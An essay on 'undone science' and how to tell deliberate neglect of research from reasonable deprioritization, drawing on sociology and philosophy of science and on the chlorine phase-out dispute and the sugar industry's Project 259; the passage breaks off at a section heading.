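# Undone Science or Reasonable Neglect: How to Tell Why Research Is Not Done

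## What "undone science" means and why the label is disputed

Undone science is a term from the sociology of science for research that nobody has funded or finished, or that scientists generally ignore, although some group outside the funding bodies considers it worth doing. Patients, environmental campaigners and people who live beside refineries have all complained that governments, companies and charities fail to fund such research. They often also allege that the research is missing because someone with money preferred not to know. Similar complaints have arisen over sugar and heart disease, gun injuries, chronic fatigue syndrome and, more recently, the risks of artificial intelligence. Funders tend to answer, sometimes correctly, that the question matters little, that nobody yet knows how to answer it, or that too few people could do the work.

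The usual definition comes from Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, an article that pooled four field studies. They apply the term to research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society organizations often consider worthy of more effort. David Hess, a social scientist who co-wrote the article, had worked with the idea for some years. Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002), in *Science Studies and Activism*, described undone science as socially relevant research that scientists neglect, often because no group has both the money and an interest in it. This wording suggests a lack of sponsors more than active opposition. Their examples were chemistry with less hazardous solvents, alternative cancer treatments and nonviolent forms of national defense.

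Hess later added a cause to the definition. His 2016 book, as quoted in *Science as Social Struggle*, a review from Science for the People, calls undone science a "structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality". Anyone who uses the term in this sense is asserting an explanation and needs evidence for it. The 2010 definition is a better starting point for finding out why research is not done, because it lets a speaker call research undone without knowing why it is missing.

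### Why research might follow the interests of those who pay

The theory behind the term, which Frickel and colleagues take from Hess, is that political and industrial elites set the agenda for both public and private research money. As research has grown more complex and expensive, fewer scientists can manage without that money. Knowledge therefore tends to accumulate where it suits the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups, and to stay thin where a movement would need it to challenge them. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is "only a tendency", because elites disagree among themselves, funding comes from many sources, scientists keep some independence, and some projects cost very little.

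One of their four studies concerns a cheap project. Residents near refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana used low-cost air samplers, known as buckets, to measure toxic chemicals in their neighborhoods. In Norco, Louisiana, Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring program after residents had documented very high concentrations. But Shell's program tracked long-term averages, which left largely unanswered the residents' original question about short spikes during flaring and accidents.

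These studies are exploratory. They rest mainly on interviews and participant observation, and three of the four deal with environmental health. Frickel and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds in other fields. Most of the studies also start from an existing dispute, so they can show how interests shape an agenda in a particular place, but not how often funders pass over a question for good reasons.

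### The objection that nearly everything is undone

A skeptic can grant all this and still deny that the label is informative. Robert Proctor, a historian of science, wrote the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), a collection on how ignorance comes about. He observes there that each answer raises two new questions, and that researchers must leave out almost everything because nobody can study everything. Money and trained people are also limited, so nearly all possible research is undone, including both trivial and vital work. For example, no one has tested whether the color of hospital doorknobs affects recovery from flu, and no one complains about that gap. If the gaps people complain about differ from the rest only in that somebody wanted them filled, then calling research "undone" tells a listener only that the speaker wanted it done. A rival group could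 draw up an equally long list, and the definition would not help a funder choose between the two.

Scholars who favor the idea concede a good deal of this. Woodhouse and colleagues accept that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research goals, so no one can prove that a given balance is wrong. They reply that ordinary academic agendas also rest largely on personal judgment, so the activist is in no worse a position than anyone else. This is fair, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer the activist's judgment to its own. They also reply that some patterns are too stark to need a formula, such as the mismatch between the research that rich countries pay for and the needs of poor ones. That works where nearly everyone already agrees on what matters, but in most disputes over research money people do not agree. It is also disputed whether philosophy can supply a neutral rule for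 judging how much effort a question deserves.

Even the claim that research is missing needs checking. Since at least 1970, when a botanist complained to the American Association for the Advancement of Science that biologists had neglected the urban environment, promoters of urban ecology have said that their discipline ignored the city. In *Ecology's inattention to the city*, Chalmandrier, Boisvert and colleagues (2024) tested this claim against publication data, Swiss species inventories and interviews with ecologists. They found ecological research in cities both before and alongside the self-declared field, some of it by people who did not call it urban ecology. They conclude that ignorance is a "relational and subjective notion", because a subject is absent only from a particular body of work, and scholars often label the gap after they have become interested in it. People who point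 to a gap may also have a stake in it, since a neglected topic helps justify founding a new field. Proctor makes the same point about grant applications, where applicants who describe a gap in knowledge also stand to gain money from it.

The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to one of the two claims accusers usually make. The first, that the research should exist, is a judgment of worth, and the skeptic is right that calling the research "undone" does not support it. The second, that the research does not exist because the funder feared the answer, is a claim about past events. Letters, budgets and rejected proposals can confirm or refute it, regardless of whose priorities are better.

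### Nonknowledge and negative knowledge

Sociologists have terms for the disagreement over whether a gap in knowledge is worth filling. Matthias Gross (2007), in *The unknown in process*, tried to organize the many terms for what people do not know, and Frickel and colleagues borrow two of his categories. *Nonknowledge* is a known gap that people consider worth filling, and *negative knowledge* is one they consider not worth filling or dangerous to fill. Gross calls gaps that nobody is aware of *nescience*. Undone science cannot be nescience, because people have to know about a gap to complain about it.

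Frickel and colleagues acknowledge that a single gap can be nonknowledge to one group and negative knowledge to another. They expect movements to see nonknowledge where elites and some researchers see negative knowledge, but in their own breast cancer material, the disagreement divided the patients' movement itself. The anthropologist Sahra Gibbon spent several years studying a leading British breast cancer charity and conducted more than forty-five interviews. A marginal group of activists saw research on environmental causes of the disease as undone science. Most advocates sided with the dominant research networks, which favored genetics, and many of the women Gibbon met thought it improper for lay people to steer the scientists at all.

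The two terms therefore describe people's opinions of a research gap without settling who is right. A funder may decline a study as pointless or as harmful, and "negative knowledge" covers both judgments, though they call for different evidence. Social movements make such judgments too. Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, points out that civil society groups campaign against research on nuclear energy, large-scale geoengineering and human enhancement, among other things. If they succeed, the people who wanted that research have as much right as anyone to call it undone.

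### Four explanations of neglect

Wehling also lists reasons why research is not done. It may offer no prospect of profit, cost too much, be politically inconvenient, or bring scientists few rewards and poor career prospects. Most such reasons fit one of four explanations, each of which requires different things to be true.

The first is *funder interest*, which means that whoever pays for research has a stake in its result, or in there being no result. The stake may lead to a deliberate decision, or it may work through ordinary incentives, as when a study would give a company nothing to sell. Low *importance* means that an answer would do little good. Low *tractability* means that a given amount of extra work would bring the answer hardly any closer. Lack of *research capacity* is a shortage of the trained people, tools or data that the work requires. Research is *deprioritized* when a funder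 has considered the question and ranked it low for reasons that the funder can state and others can check. An outsider may still call it undone, and both descriptions can be correct. A question that no funder considered is not deprioritized, even if someone later thinks of an excellent reason for having skipped it.

Low importance, low tractability and lack of capacity were respectable reasons for refusing to fund research long before anyone spoke of undone science. Alvin Weinberg (1963) set them out in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* while he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government center for nuclear research. Federal spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, which had let administrators avoid choosing between fields. Weinberg expected this to end. He proposed two "internal" criteria, which only specialists can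 judge: whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. He also proposed three "external" criteria. Technological merit is whether the work serves a practical end already judged worthwhile, scientific merit is how much it illuminates neighboring fields, and social merit is what it contributes to human welfare and values.

Readiness is close to tractability, and the three merits together amount to importance. Competence covers only part of research capacity, since it concerns the quality of the people, not their tools or data. But Weinberg also argued that a shortage of truly competent people would limit science even if money did not. Victor Weisskopf, a fellow physicist, accepted the three external criteria, though he disagreed with Weinberg on another point in *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964).

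Weinberg then graded five fields, and his grades show that a field can do well on some criteria and still be marked down on another. He thought it right that the behavioral sciences received little money, solely on grounds of tractability. They had good people and bore on every aspect of human existence, but their practitioners did not see clearly how to attack the important problems. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he marked it down because it seemed remote from human welfare and from the rest of science while absorbing brilliant people whom other fields needed. Molecular biology scored highly on nearly everything but lacked people rather than money, so he wanted to subsidize more graduate students and research fellows. "There is nobody to fund" is therefore a weaker reason for refusal than it sounds, at least for a question that matters, because a shortage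 of people can be a reason to spend more on training.

Weinberg's criteria matter most for expensive research. He accepted that society could support small-scale science with no outside merit, as long as it was ripe and well done. A tight budget therefore better explains why nobody built an accelerator than why nobody ran a cheap survey.

Funder interest is not among the criteria, but Weinberg knew that interests could affect how the criteria were applied. Only specialists in a field are qualified to judge its readiness and competence, and on panels of such specialists, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He admitted that he was biased about nuclear energy, his own field, and then declared it very ripe, socially valuable and deserving of strong support. A funder can give reasons that fit the criteria, and even believe them, while its interests bias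 how it scores the research.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. The first is the native state from which all inquiry starts. The second comes from selective attention, because looking at one thing means neglecting another. The third is a strategy, which somebody creates and maintains on purpose.

Proctor illustrates selective attention with work by his co-editor, Londa Schiebinger. European colonizers brought home the potato and quinine, but not the knowledge of plants that could end a pregnancy, such as the peacock flower. Their governments wanted growing populations, and such plants were a low priority. Proctor thinks it possible that nobody ever decided to ignore this knowledge. His example of strategy is the tobacco industry. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a research council that went on to spend hundreds of millions of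 dollars, mostly on basic biochemistry and very little on whether smoking causes disease. The industry could then claim to be studying the problem. The manufacturer Brown & Williamson described the aim in an internal 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." Proctor is a partisan here because he has testified against the industry in court, but the memo comes from the company itself.

The two research portfolios, meaning all the projects each sponsor supported, look much alike. Each includes plenty of work related to the missing question but little on the question itself. Telling them apart requires evidence about how the sponsors chose what to support. Cigarette makers also demanded more research in order to delay regulation, so such a demand can itself be part of the strategy.

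Chalmandrier and colleagues note that researchers can study strategic ignorance through the interests it serves and the tactics that protect it, but ignorance that arises as a side effect of other choices is harder to trace. Deliberate neglect is therefore likely to be overrepresented among the best-documented cases, and a reader who knows only the famous scandals will probably overestimate how common it is.

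A gap can also have more than one cause. Proctor suspects that the neglect of the colonial plants was partly deliberate and partly inadvertent, with no clear boundary between the two. Alternatives to chlorine chemistry, a case from Frickel and colleagues, lacked both money and a body of trained scientists. Some causes fall outside the four explanations. Joanna Kempner, another of the six authors, and colleagues interviewed forty-one researchers at prestigious American universities about work they would not do. Alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but saw the idea as politically taboo in a country where Alcoholics Anonymous had defined treatment as lifelong abstinence. Other researchers avoided experiments on primates because they feared attacks by animal rights activists. Neither the funder's interests nor the merits of the question explain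 these decisions.

One reason for not doing research can also lead to another over time. Proctor observes that once suppression or apathy has made something unknown, it can often stay unknown without further effort. A funder that severely underfunds a field for twenty years, for whatever motive, may later refuse to support it because, truthfully, too few people can do the work. Judging that refusal requires knowing when the shortage began and what funding was available before then.

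## The chlorine dispute and the search for a neutral standard

In the early 1990s, environmental campaigners and an official advisory body proposed that the chemical industry give up most uses of chlorine. Much of the argument centered on the Great Lakes, where extensive chemical manufacturing had left serious contamination. The industry fought the proposal, and the American and Canadian governments would not adopt it. The dispute was mainly about regulation, but each side also had its own view of which research was missing. The dispute is therefore a useful test of whether people who disagree about policy can share a *standard of worth*, a rule for judging how much effort a research question deserves.

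Jeff Howard's account of the dispute is one of the four studies that Frickel and colleagues brought together. He interviewed twenty-seven people, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, and read both sides' published arguments.

### Two rules and two lists of missing research

There are thousands of chlorinated chemicals. Some of the best known, such as the pesticide DDT and the industrial fluids called PCBs, proved toxic and persisted in the environment. American and Canadian regulators dealt with such chemicals one at a time and restricted a compound only after a detailed risk calculation had shown it was harmful, so the burden of proof fell on the public. Howard calls this approach the risk paradigm.

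Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a body that advises the U.S. and Canadian governments, favored a precautionary rule. They argued that toxicology and long experience with compounds like DDT justified presuming the whole class of chlorinated compounds dangerous for the time being. Companies would have to show that any compound they wanted to keep using was both essential and safe. The proposed phase-out became known as the "chlorine sunset". Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, which spoke for the industry, answered that nobody could say what a product would do in the environment without examining its own physical and chemical characteristics.

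Under the risk paradigm, government scientists investigated compounds one at a time, while companies kept developing new chlorinated products. Supporters of the sunset saw two gaps: nobody was systematically checking the full range of chlorinated compounds, and very few people were developing chlorine-free chemicals and processes. The industry did not regard the lack of alternatives as a gap, because it considered chlorine chemistry technically and economically inevitable. One industry supporter dismissed the sunset as a veiled attempt to return to "a pre-industrial Eden".

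The precautionary rule would also have left gaps in research. Companies would have put their effort into alternatives and studied only the few chlorinated compounds they hoped to defend as essential. Howard thought they could afford such studies and would have a profit motive for doing them. But much other work on chlorinated compounds would have lost its purpose, and chemists who had spent their careers on these compounds would have had their own list of undone science. Frickel and colleagues count this work among the research that Greenpeace thought deserved less attention.

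Regulatory rules can also determine whether existing research counts. The Louisiana residents who sampled the air with buckets collected each sample over a few minutes, whereas the state's limits for individual toxic compounds were averages over eight hours or a year. Activists claimed that a 2001 sample from near an oil refinery in New Sarpy showed 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Jim Hazlett, an official at the state's environmental agency, objected to such comparisons, and he read the standard correctly. But setting limits as long-term averages assumes that averages matter more for health than short peaks do, and the residents wanted scientists to examine that assumption.

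### Undoable science

Supporters of the sunset believed that nobody could test every chlorinated compound, so they did not ask governments to do it. With by-products and breakdown products included, there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of compounds, far more than any budget would cover. The Commission also pointed out in 1992 that companies could not precisely predict or control which mixture of compounds a process would yield. The compounds interact with living systems in ways too complex for anyone to declare a given concentration safe. Howard calls such research *undoable science*, because both the resources and the technical means for it are lacking.

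Undoable science is an extreme case of low tractability. A government needs no guilty motive to leave impossible work undone, so it is unfair to infer one from the gap. Howard objects instead that as long as officials and the public think the testing is merely unfinished, every call for more research on individual compounds supports a rule that cannot work as intended. Campaigners who demand more studies may therefore strengthen the policy they oppose.

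This argument shows that one-by-one regulation will probably miss some harmful compounds, but not how many, or whether the harm would outweigh the losses from giving up chlorine. Regulators also had options between testing every compound and condemning the whole class, such as testing compounds in chemically similar groups or starting with those made in bulk. Howard took the claim that systematic testing was impossible largely from the sunset's supporters and gave no estimate of what it would cost.

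The shortage of alternatives to chlorine needs a different explanation, since Howard considered research on them technically feasible. Joe Thornton, a leading supporter of the sunset, argued in a 2000 book that a century of technological, economic and political momentum had drawn industrial research toward chlorine. Even an informant at the Commission who opposed its recommendation agreed that the world could manage without chlorine, but thought people were "captives of our past". On this account, companies invested in what they already knew how to make and sell, and no sizable group of chemists formed around the alternatives, without anyone having to suppress research. Funder interest, through ordinary incentives, probably led to a lack of research capacity.

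The Commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting the sunset in the mid-1990s, and North American policy did not visibly change. In 2001 an international treaty on persistent pollutants required countries to phase out twelve substances, all chlorinated. Campaigners could take this as support for suspecting the whole class, but the negotiators had selected each substance for its own well-documented properties, the approach the industry had always said regulators should take.

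### Divided movements and research that activists stop

Two other studies in the same article make it hard to treat the chlorine dispute as a contest between an industry and the public, and to settle it with the public's list of missing research.

Sahra Gibbon studied a British breast cancer charity where most advocates did not share a minority's wish for more research on environmental causes. She traces their attitude to the way Britain has paid for cancer research since the early twentieth century, first through philanthropy and then through public fundraising. Supporters saw raising money as their contribution. One woman read about the charity's fundraising challenge while having chemotherapy, felt a need to give something back, and later helped edit its leaflets. Many advocates feared that training more patients to influence research would lower its standard, but a few wanted the training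 so that scientists would take them seriously.

Frickel and colleagues suggest that mainstream research may "capture" parts of a movement in this way. That may be true, but the same suggestion could be used to discount any patient who disagrees with the activists. The women themselves said they did not understand the science well enough to direct it, which is a sensible reason. Research on environmental causes may also expand without any victory for the activists, because geneticists have become interested in how genes and environment interact.

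The other study, by Joanna Kempner, draws on forty-one interviews with researchers in fields from microbiology to sociology about work they would not do. Formal rules explained some of what they avoided, but more often they followed unwritten rules, learned when activists or other critics attacked their own work or a colleague's. Some said colleagues had received razor blades in the mail. One refused to talk until the interviewer proved she did not belong to an animal rights organization. Several drug and alcohol researchers were reluctant to study programs that hand out clean needles or free condoms, because groups opposed to such programs might cause a controversy.

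Kempner chose the fields to capture a range of experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common such decisions are. They show that activists can cause research to go undone even when no funder refuses to pay. If a scientist never writes the proposal, the funder's files will contain no rejected application. Frickel and colleagues are ambivalent, because groups with little power may gain a voice in science this way, but the research is dropped in private, often without public discussion and sometimes through intimidation.

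### Equal shares and scientific freedom

Since neither an industry nor a movement can supply a neutral standard, one might ask instead whether the research as a whole is balanced. Hopf's philosophy dissertation, *Imbalance and the State of Research* (2020), examines this idea and uses the chlorine dispute as one of its examples. Hopf defines imbalance as too little or too much research of some kind, even if every individual study is sound.

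The simplest definition of balance is an equal distribution of effort, which Hopf rejects as both impossible and undesirable. Nobody can study everything, and doing no research at all would also satisfy the rule. Even across a short list of topics, equal spending would waste money on projects that promise little. Anyone can also make a body of research look lopsided by choosing suitable categories, such as papers whose first author has a surname beginning with D.

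On a more attractive definition, research is balanced when it matches what scientists would have done if governments, companies and campaigners had left them alone. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for leaving them alone in a 1962 essay, *The Republic of Science*. He compared scientists to people working together on a jigsaw puzzle. Nobody can plan the solution in advance, so the quickest method is for each person to watch what the others have fitted and add whichever piece now fits. Scientists likewise choose problems that suit their skills in light of the latest results, and this coordinates their work without anyone in charge. They also know neighboring fields well enough to judge them, and these overlapping judgments keep standards roughly equal across science. Polanyi argued that a central authority would know less than scientists jointly know and could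 not steer them toward practical benefits, which he thought were largely unpredictable.

If Polanyi is right, a question that no competent scientist takes up is probably not yet ripe for study or not very interesting, and outsiders should hesitate to call it neglected. This is a serious argument about basic science, but it is much weaker for chlorine, where companies had directed much of the research toward products they could sell and the missing work had a fairly predictable use. Alvin Weinberg's worry about expert panels also applies, since scientists who judge their own field are hardly impartial.

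Hopf gives further reasons for doubt. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz has complained that researchers who answer to nobody outside science can lose sight of the people their work should help. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt defends scientific freedom but distinguishes the freedom to choose methods from the freedom to choose goals, and says either may have to give way to other public interests. Some gaps also come from within science. Academic career pressures, for example, help explain why biologists have ignored many human genes, and those pressures would remain if outside influence were removed.

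Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give a more detailed account of how scientists should choose which ideas to pursue. They propose that competent evaluators weigh an idea's likely intellectual benefits, such as explanatory power and agreement with evidence, against its costs, though they accept that this can rarely be done by calculation. For disputes about neglect, their most useful distinction is between an idea that is worth pursuing at all and one that is worth pursuing ahead of its rivals. People who allege neglect often show only that a missing study would be worthwhile, but a funder with a fixed budget needs to know what other work to give up for it. But because Duerr and Fischer count intellectual benefits, their account is little help to residents who want to know whether their air is safe.

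### Productiveness and justice

Hopf proposes to start from trustworthiness. The public relies on science for decisions, and it can reasonably trust science only if research is productive and just. Trustworthiness is therefore the reason to care about how research is distributed, and productiveness and justice are the criteria for judging that distribution.

Productiveness is relative to a stated alternative. A critic must describe another distribution of research and show that the existing one does worse in at least one respect. The existing distribution may leave people with more false beliefs or unaware of questions that matter to them. It may lead to more mistakes or more inaction in practical decisions, or reduce these risks less for the same money. This requirement improves on pointing to a gap because the critic has to say what should have happened instead.

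Research can be unjust if it serves one group less well than another and nobody can justify the difference. Excluding a group from decisions about research makes this more likely. Hopf also considers whether exclusion is wrong in itself, because it denies people the standing they deserve as sources of knowledge. If so, the process would be unfair, but the resulting research would not necessarily be unbalanced.

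The chlorine dispute shows the limits of these criteria. Hopf finds no basis for judging which of the two research programs was more efficient, because nobody had compared their costs. For practical decisions, testing compounds one by one would leave more harmful ones on the market, while a presumption against the whole class would condemn more harmless ones. Hopf treats health as a basic interest that outweighs company profits, and so judges the existing research less productive than the precautionary alternative. Every distribution of research would also disadvantage somebody, so Hopf settles the question of justice by again ranking health above profit.

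Most people would accept that ranking, but it settles the case less firmly than it appears to. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make many medicines, so a broad phase-out could also put health at risk. The proposal allowed for essential uses, but the dispute then depends on how strictly to define "essential" and who bears the consequences of a mistake. Hopf's criteria require both sides to state their assumptions, but someone with a different view of those risks would not have to accept the resulting verdict.

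### What ideal deliberators would choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has tried to settle research priorities by asking what a fair discussion would decide. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and a further book in 2011, Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its research agenda matches the one that ideal deliberators would choose. They would represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born. They would learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve, and would care about one another's needs as well as their own. Kitcher thinks real institutions should aim to produce roughly the same agenda by whatever means work, since the discussion itself would be impossible to hold.

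Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's imaginary deliberators would decide. The political philosopher John Rawls also relied on imaginary deliberators, but he gave them a simpler task. They knew nothing of their own place in society, wanted the same basic goods, and chose from a short list of principles of justice, yet philosophers still argue over which principle they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators are as diverse as real people and must decide how much support every available project should get. An actual citizens' panel could not replace them, because no panel could represent everyone or give its members the required knowledge and goodwill.

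Biomedical research has long concentrated on treatments that mostly benefit well-off patients. Kitcher argues that ideal deliberators would instead adopt a "fair-share" principle, under which, leaving tractability aside, each disease would receive research in proportion to its share of the suffering caused by all diseases. Larroulet Philippi replies that the deliberators might equally well give priority to the people who are worst off. They might also disagree about tractability. It is efficient to fund research on diseases where progress costs least, but someone with a stubborn disease may have an equal claim to help, which could justify spending as much or more on it. A principle based on suffering also can't be used to compare medicine with education or cosmology.

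This objection succeeds against well-ordered science as a complete ranking of research, but more limited judgments are still possible. Kitcher had argued that attempts to improve science without an ideal would be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers with a point from the economist Amartya Sen, that people can often recognize an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. In medicine, for example, deliberators would probably all move some money toward the neglected diseases of poor countries, whether they cared most about total suffering, the worst off or equal effort for each disease. These principles differ on how much to move and when to stop. A critic can therefore make a fairly strong case about an extreme imbalance, but not about a modest one.

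### Unstated norms in the study of ignorance

Scholars who expose manufactured ignorance also need a standard, although they do not always state one. *Tensions in agnotology* (2015), by the philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto, finds implicit norms in this literature that conflict with its descriptions of how industries produce ignorance. A historian who writes that an industry kept the public ignorant of something implies that the public ought to have known it. Danelon (2015) observes in *Ignorance Production and Corporate Science* that nobody can identify knowledge that "should be but isn't" without some view of what science is for.

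Robert Proctor answers that a partisan can still do objective work, because objectivity belongs to a scientist's method and advocacy to the scientist's commitments. Danelon reports Fernández Pinto's reply that, by Proctor's own findings, commercial interests affected how scientists designed experiments and interpreted data, so values had reached the method too. This reply leaves the evidence against the tobacco industry intact, but it means that the evidence cannot also supply the standard for condemning the industry's choice of research topics.

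Fernández Pinto (2019), in *Scientific ignorance*, adopts Proctor's distinction between selective and deliberate ignorance. She adds that a selective choice may be scientifically sound and still harm society, for example by passing over questions that matter mainly to poor people. But critics and funders can disagree about what counts as harm.

In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) base legitimate criticism of research on breaches of its own norms. They describe the pursuit of a scientific idea as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and take their examples from grant review, neuroscience and sociology. This approach suits some complaints about neglect. If Shell offered its monitoring program in Norco as a reply to the residents' question about pollution spikes, a critic can fairly say that it answered a different question, without ranking air monitoring against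 other uses of the money. The approach is less helpful when nobody has taken up a question and the dispute is over whether anyone should.

### Holding funders to their own declarations

The relativity objection, that a charge of neglect reflects only the accuser's priorities, is therefore correct about many charges. None of these standards can show that a funder should have moved a moderate sum from one respectable question to another. The objection is much weaker when all plausible standards agree. It hardly applies when a funder has publicly declared a standard and then broken it, because the critic can judge the funder by its own priorities.

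When American cigarette makers announced their research council, they made a public promise that critics could hold them to. As Fernández Pinto recounts in *To Know or Better Not to*, they placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising support for further research on smoking and health. The council then funded work on heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones and nervous tension, and treated smoking as only one of many environmental factors. As soon as it announced its first grants, the surgeon Alton Ochsner complained that it had apparently ruled out the critical question of how to make smoking less deadly. We can see that these grants did not fulfill the promise without deciding how much money lung cancer deserves.

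Howard reports no comparable promise from the chlorine companies to develop alternatives, so their critics had to defend a standard of their own. Even when a funder breaks such a promise, it may have drifted from its stated purpose through poor management rather than by intent. In the tobacco case, the stronger sign of intent is that the council's lawyers screened every grant application first, with future lawsuits in mind.

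## The sugar industry's Project 259: reading motive from documents

The evidence of intent is much weaker for Project 259, a rat study that the American sugar industry funded from 1968 to 1970. Cristin Kearns, a dentist at the University of California, San Francisco, found records of the study in a university archive. In *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) argue that the industry's research foundation probably ended the study because the results threatened sugar. The Sugar Association, the industry's trade body, blames delay and cost. Kearns and colleagues quote no document in which the foundation gives a reason for ending the study, so any charge of deliberate ignorance must rest on circumstantial evidence.

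### What the foundation paid for

In the 1960s, scientists disagreed about whether sucrose, or table sugar, raised triglycerides more than starch did. Triglycerides are blood fats, and high levels are associated with heart disease. Some animal experiments on cholesterol, another blood fat, gave tentative evidence that gut bacteria were involved. Rats fed starch had lower cholesterol than rats fed sucrose, but when experimenters added an antibiotic to both diets, cholesterol rose only in the starch-fed rats.

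John Hickson, the foundation's vice president of research, had been interested in this since at least 1965. According to a later internal report, the idea behind Project 259 was that undigested starch in the gut might account for the differences between the two diets. That result could have suited the industry, because it would have attributed the differences to starch rather than to harm from sugar. The foundation paid for the study even though nobody could be sure it would produce that result.

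The foundation chose W.F.R. Pover, a researcher at the University of Birmingham in England, to run the project. Pover used germ-free rats, which have no gut bacteria because they are raised in isolators. If sugar raises triglycerides in ordinary rats but not in germ-free ones, bacteria are probably responsible. The foundation first approved 15 months of funding, from June 1968 to September 1969. When its representatives visited in June 1969, equipment for the main experiment had been slow to arrive, and Pover had completed only preliminary work. The foundation extended the funding to September 1970, for a total of 27 months and $29,304.

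The preliminary work had already produced one awkward finding. Rats fed sucrose had less of an inhibitor of the enzyme beta-glucuronidase in their urine than rats on a basic diet. Other researchers had associated high urinary levels of this enzyme with bladder cancer. In its September 1969 report, the foundation itself called the finding "one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference" between rats fed sucrose and rats fed starch.

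In August 1970 Pover sent results from the main experiment. Triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet, and their values did not overlap with those of rats on the basic diet. Pover needed about 18 more weeks to finish, roughly 12 more than the foundation had agreed to fund. On September 10 Hickson reported to industry executives on how useful the foundation's projects had been, and put the value of Project 259 at "nil". The foundation did not approve the extra 12 weeks, which would have cost about $3,000 at the project's average rate of spending.

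### What remained untested

Pover had not yet taken two essential steps. The first was to feed the starch diet to some of the rats in the main experiment. The basic diet was a pellet of cereal, soybean and fish meal with yeast and vitamins, so it differed from the sugar diet in much more than its starch. The second was to give the germ-free rats ordinary gut bacteria and see whether the same sugar diet would then raise their triglycerides. Pover wrote that this step would settle the role of bacteria. Until then, the main experiment had linked sugar to lower triglycerides, and the result would count against sugar only if the next step came out as Pover expected. Kearns and colleagues describe the comparison animals in their abstract as conventional rats. If they were, the two groups differed in both diet and bacteria, and Pover could not yet attribute the result to either.

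A 1974 foundation summary complicates this account because it reports a significant rise in triglycerides in sucrose-fed rats with ordinary bacteria, a result Pover still lacked in August 1970. Pover may have continued the work for a while, or the summary may be loosely worded. Kearns and colleagues reasonably take it as confirmation that the industry saw the findings as unfavorable. But the foundation issued it more than three years after refusing the money, so it is weak evidence of what Hickson believed at the time of the refusal.

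The link to cancer was weaker still, because it rested on an enzyme inhibitor in urine and not on tumors. Kearns and her co-author Stanton Glantz accept this. Vice's *The Sugar Industry Killed a Study 50 Years Ago* reported that they do not claim sugar causes cancer and want only further research.

But even a hint of cancer could be commercially dangerous. Under a 1958 law, a food that caused cancer in animals could lose its "generally recognized as safe" status. In October 1969 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew that status from cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, after rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumors. The sugar industry had been looking for such evidence. According to Mother Jones' *Document Dive*, its research arm spent more than $600,000 studying the health effects of cyclamates, about twenty times the cost of Project 259. Hickson explained that an industry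 facing such a cheap rival had "better find some brickbat" to throw. He almost certainly saw that a rat study could damage sugar too.

### The Sugar Association's reply

The Sugar Association (2017) responded on the day the article appeared. It said it had searched its archives and found three reasons for ending the study, none related to the findings: the study was significantly delayed, it was over budget as a result, and the delay overlapped with the Sugar Research Foundation's reorganization into the International Sugar Research Foundation. It added that there had been plans to continue the study with funding from the British Nutrition Foundation, but that these were not carried out, for reasons it did not know. It also dismissed the article as speculation by researchers funded by known critics of the industry, and complained that the researchers had never contacted it.

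In *Sugar industry withheld possible evidence of cancer link 50 years ago*, a report for PBS NewsHour (Carey, 2017), the Association's president, Courtney Gaine, said that the foundation had handed the project over to the British body and that the Association's records of it end there. Gaine also noted that one of the historians' funders was Gary Taubes, author of *The Case Against Sugar*. Another had given $500,000 to support a lawsuit in favor of taxes on sugary drinks. These ties are a reason to check which documents the historians chose to quote, but they do not change what Hickson wrote in 1970.

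The historians' own evidence supports much of this reply. Kearns and colleagues describe the equipment delay, and Glantz conceded to Vice that there was a small budget overrun. But he objected that delays are normal in research and that the findings are preliminary only because the foundation stopped paying.

The reorganization's role is harder to judge. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015), an earlier article on the industry's dental research, dates it to 1968, two years before the refusal, and reports that the new body kept supporting existing projects. One was Project 269, which sought an enzyme and a vaccine against tooth decay so that people could keep eating sugar. The reorganization therefore did not automatically end a project. Yet the 2017 article places Hickson's September 1970 assessment within a strategic review "during the transition"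 between the two bodies. The change may well have prompted the review, even if it did not determine the verdict on Pover's work.

The foundation's annual report for 1969–70 recorded that Pover hoped for continuing support from elsewhere. This fits the Association's account of a plan to find other money, though it does not mention the British Nutrition Foundation or suggest that anyone had promised funds. It also fits poorly with an attempt to suppress the work, since a foundation that wanted secrecy would have had reason to discourage Pover from seeking other funding. Kearns and colleagues report no instruction to Pover to keep the results private.

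They also admit that they do not know why the results were never published. Pover may have failed to find money in time, or may have finished the work and found it unpublishable. They correctly point out that either event would have come after the refusal and so could not have been a reason for it. But this also means that the lack of a publication does little to explain the refusal. They suggest that the foundation knew Pover had no new funder and expected the work to stop. They call this plausible, and their evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

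### What "nil" may have meant

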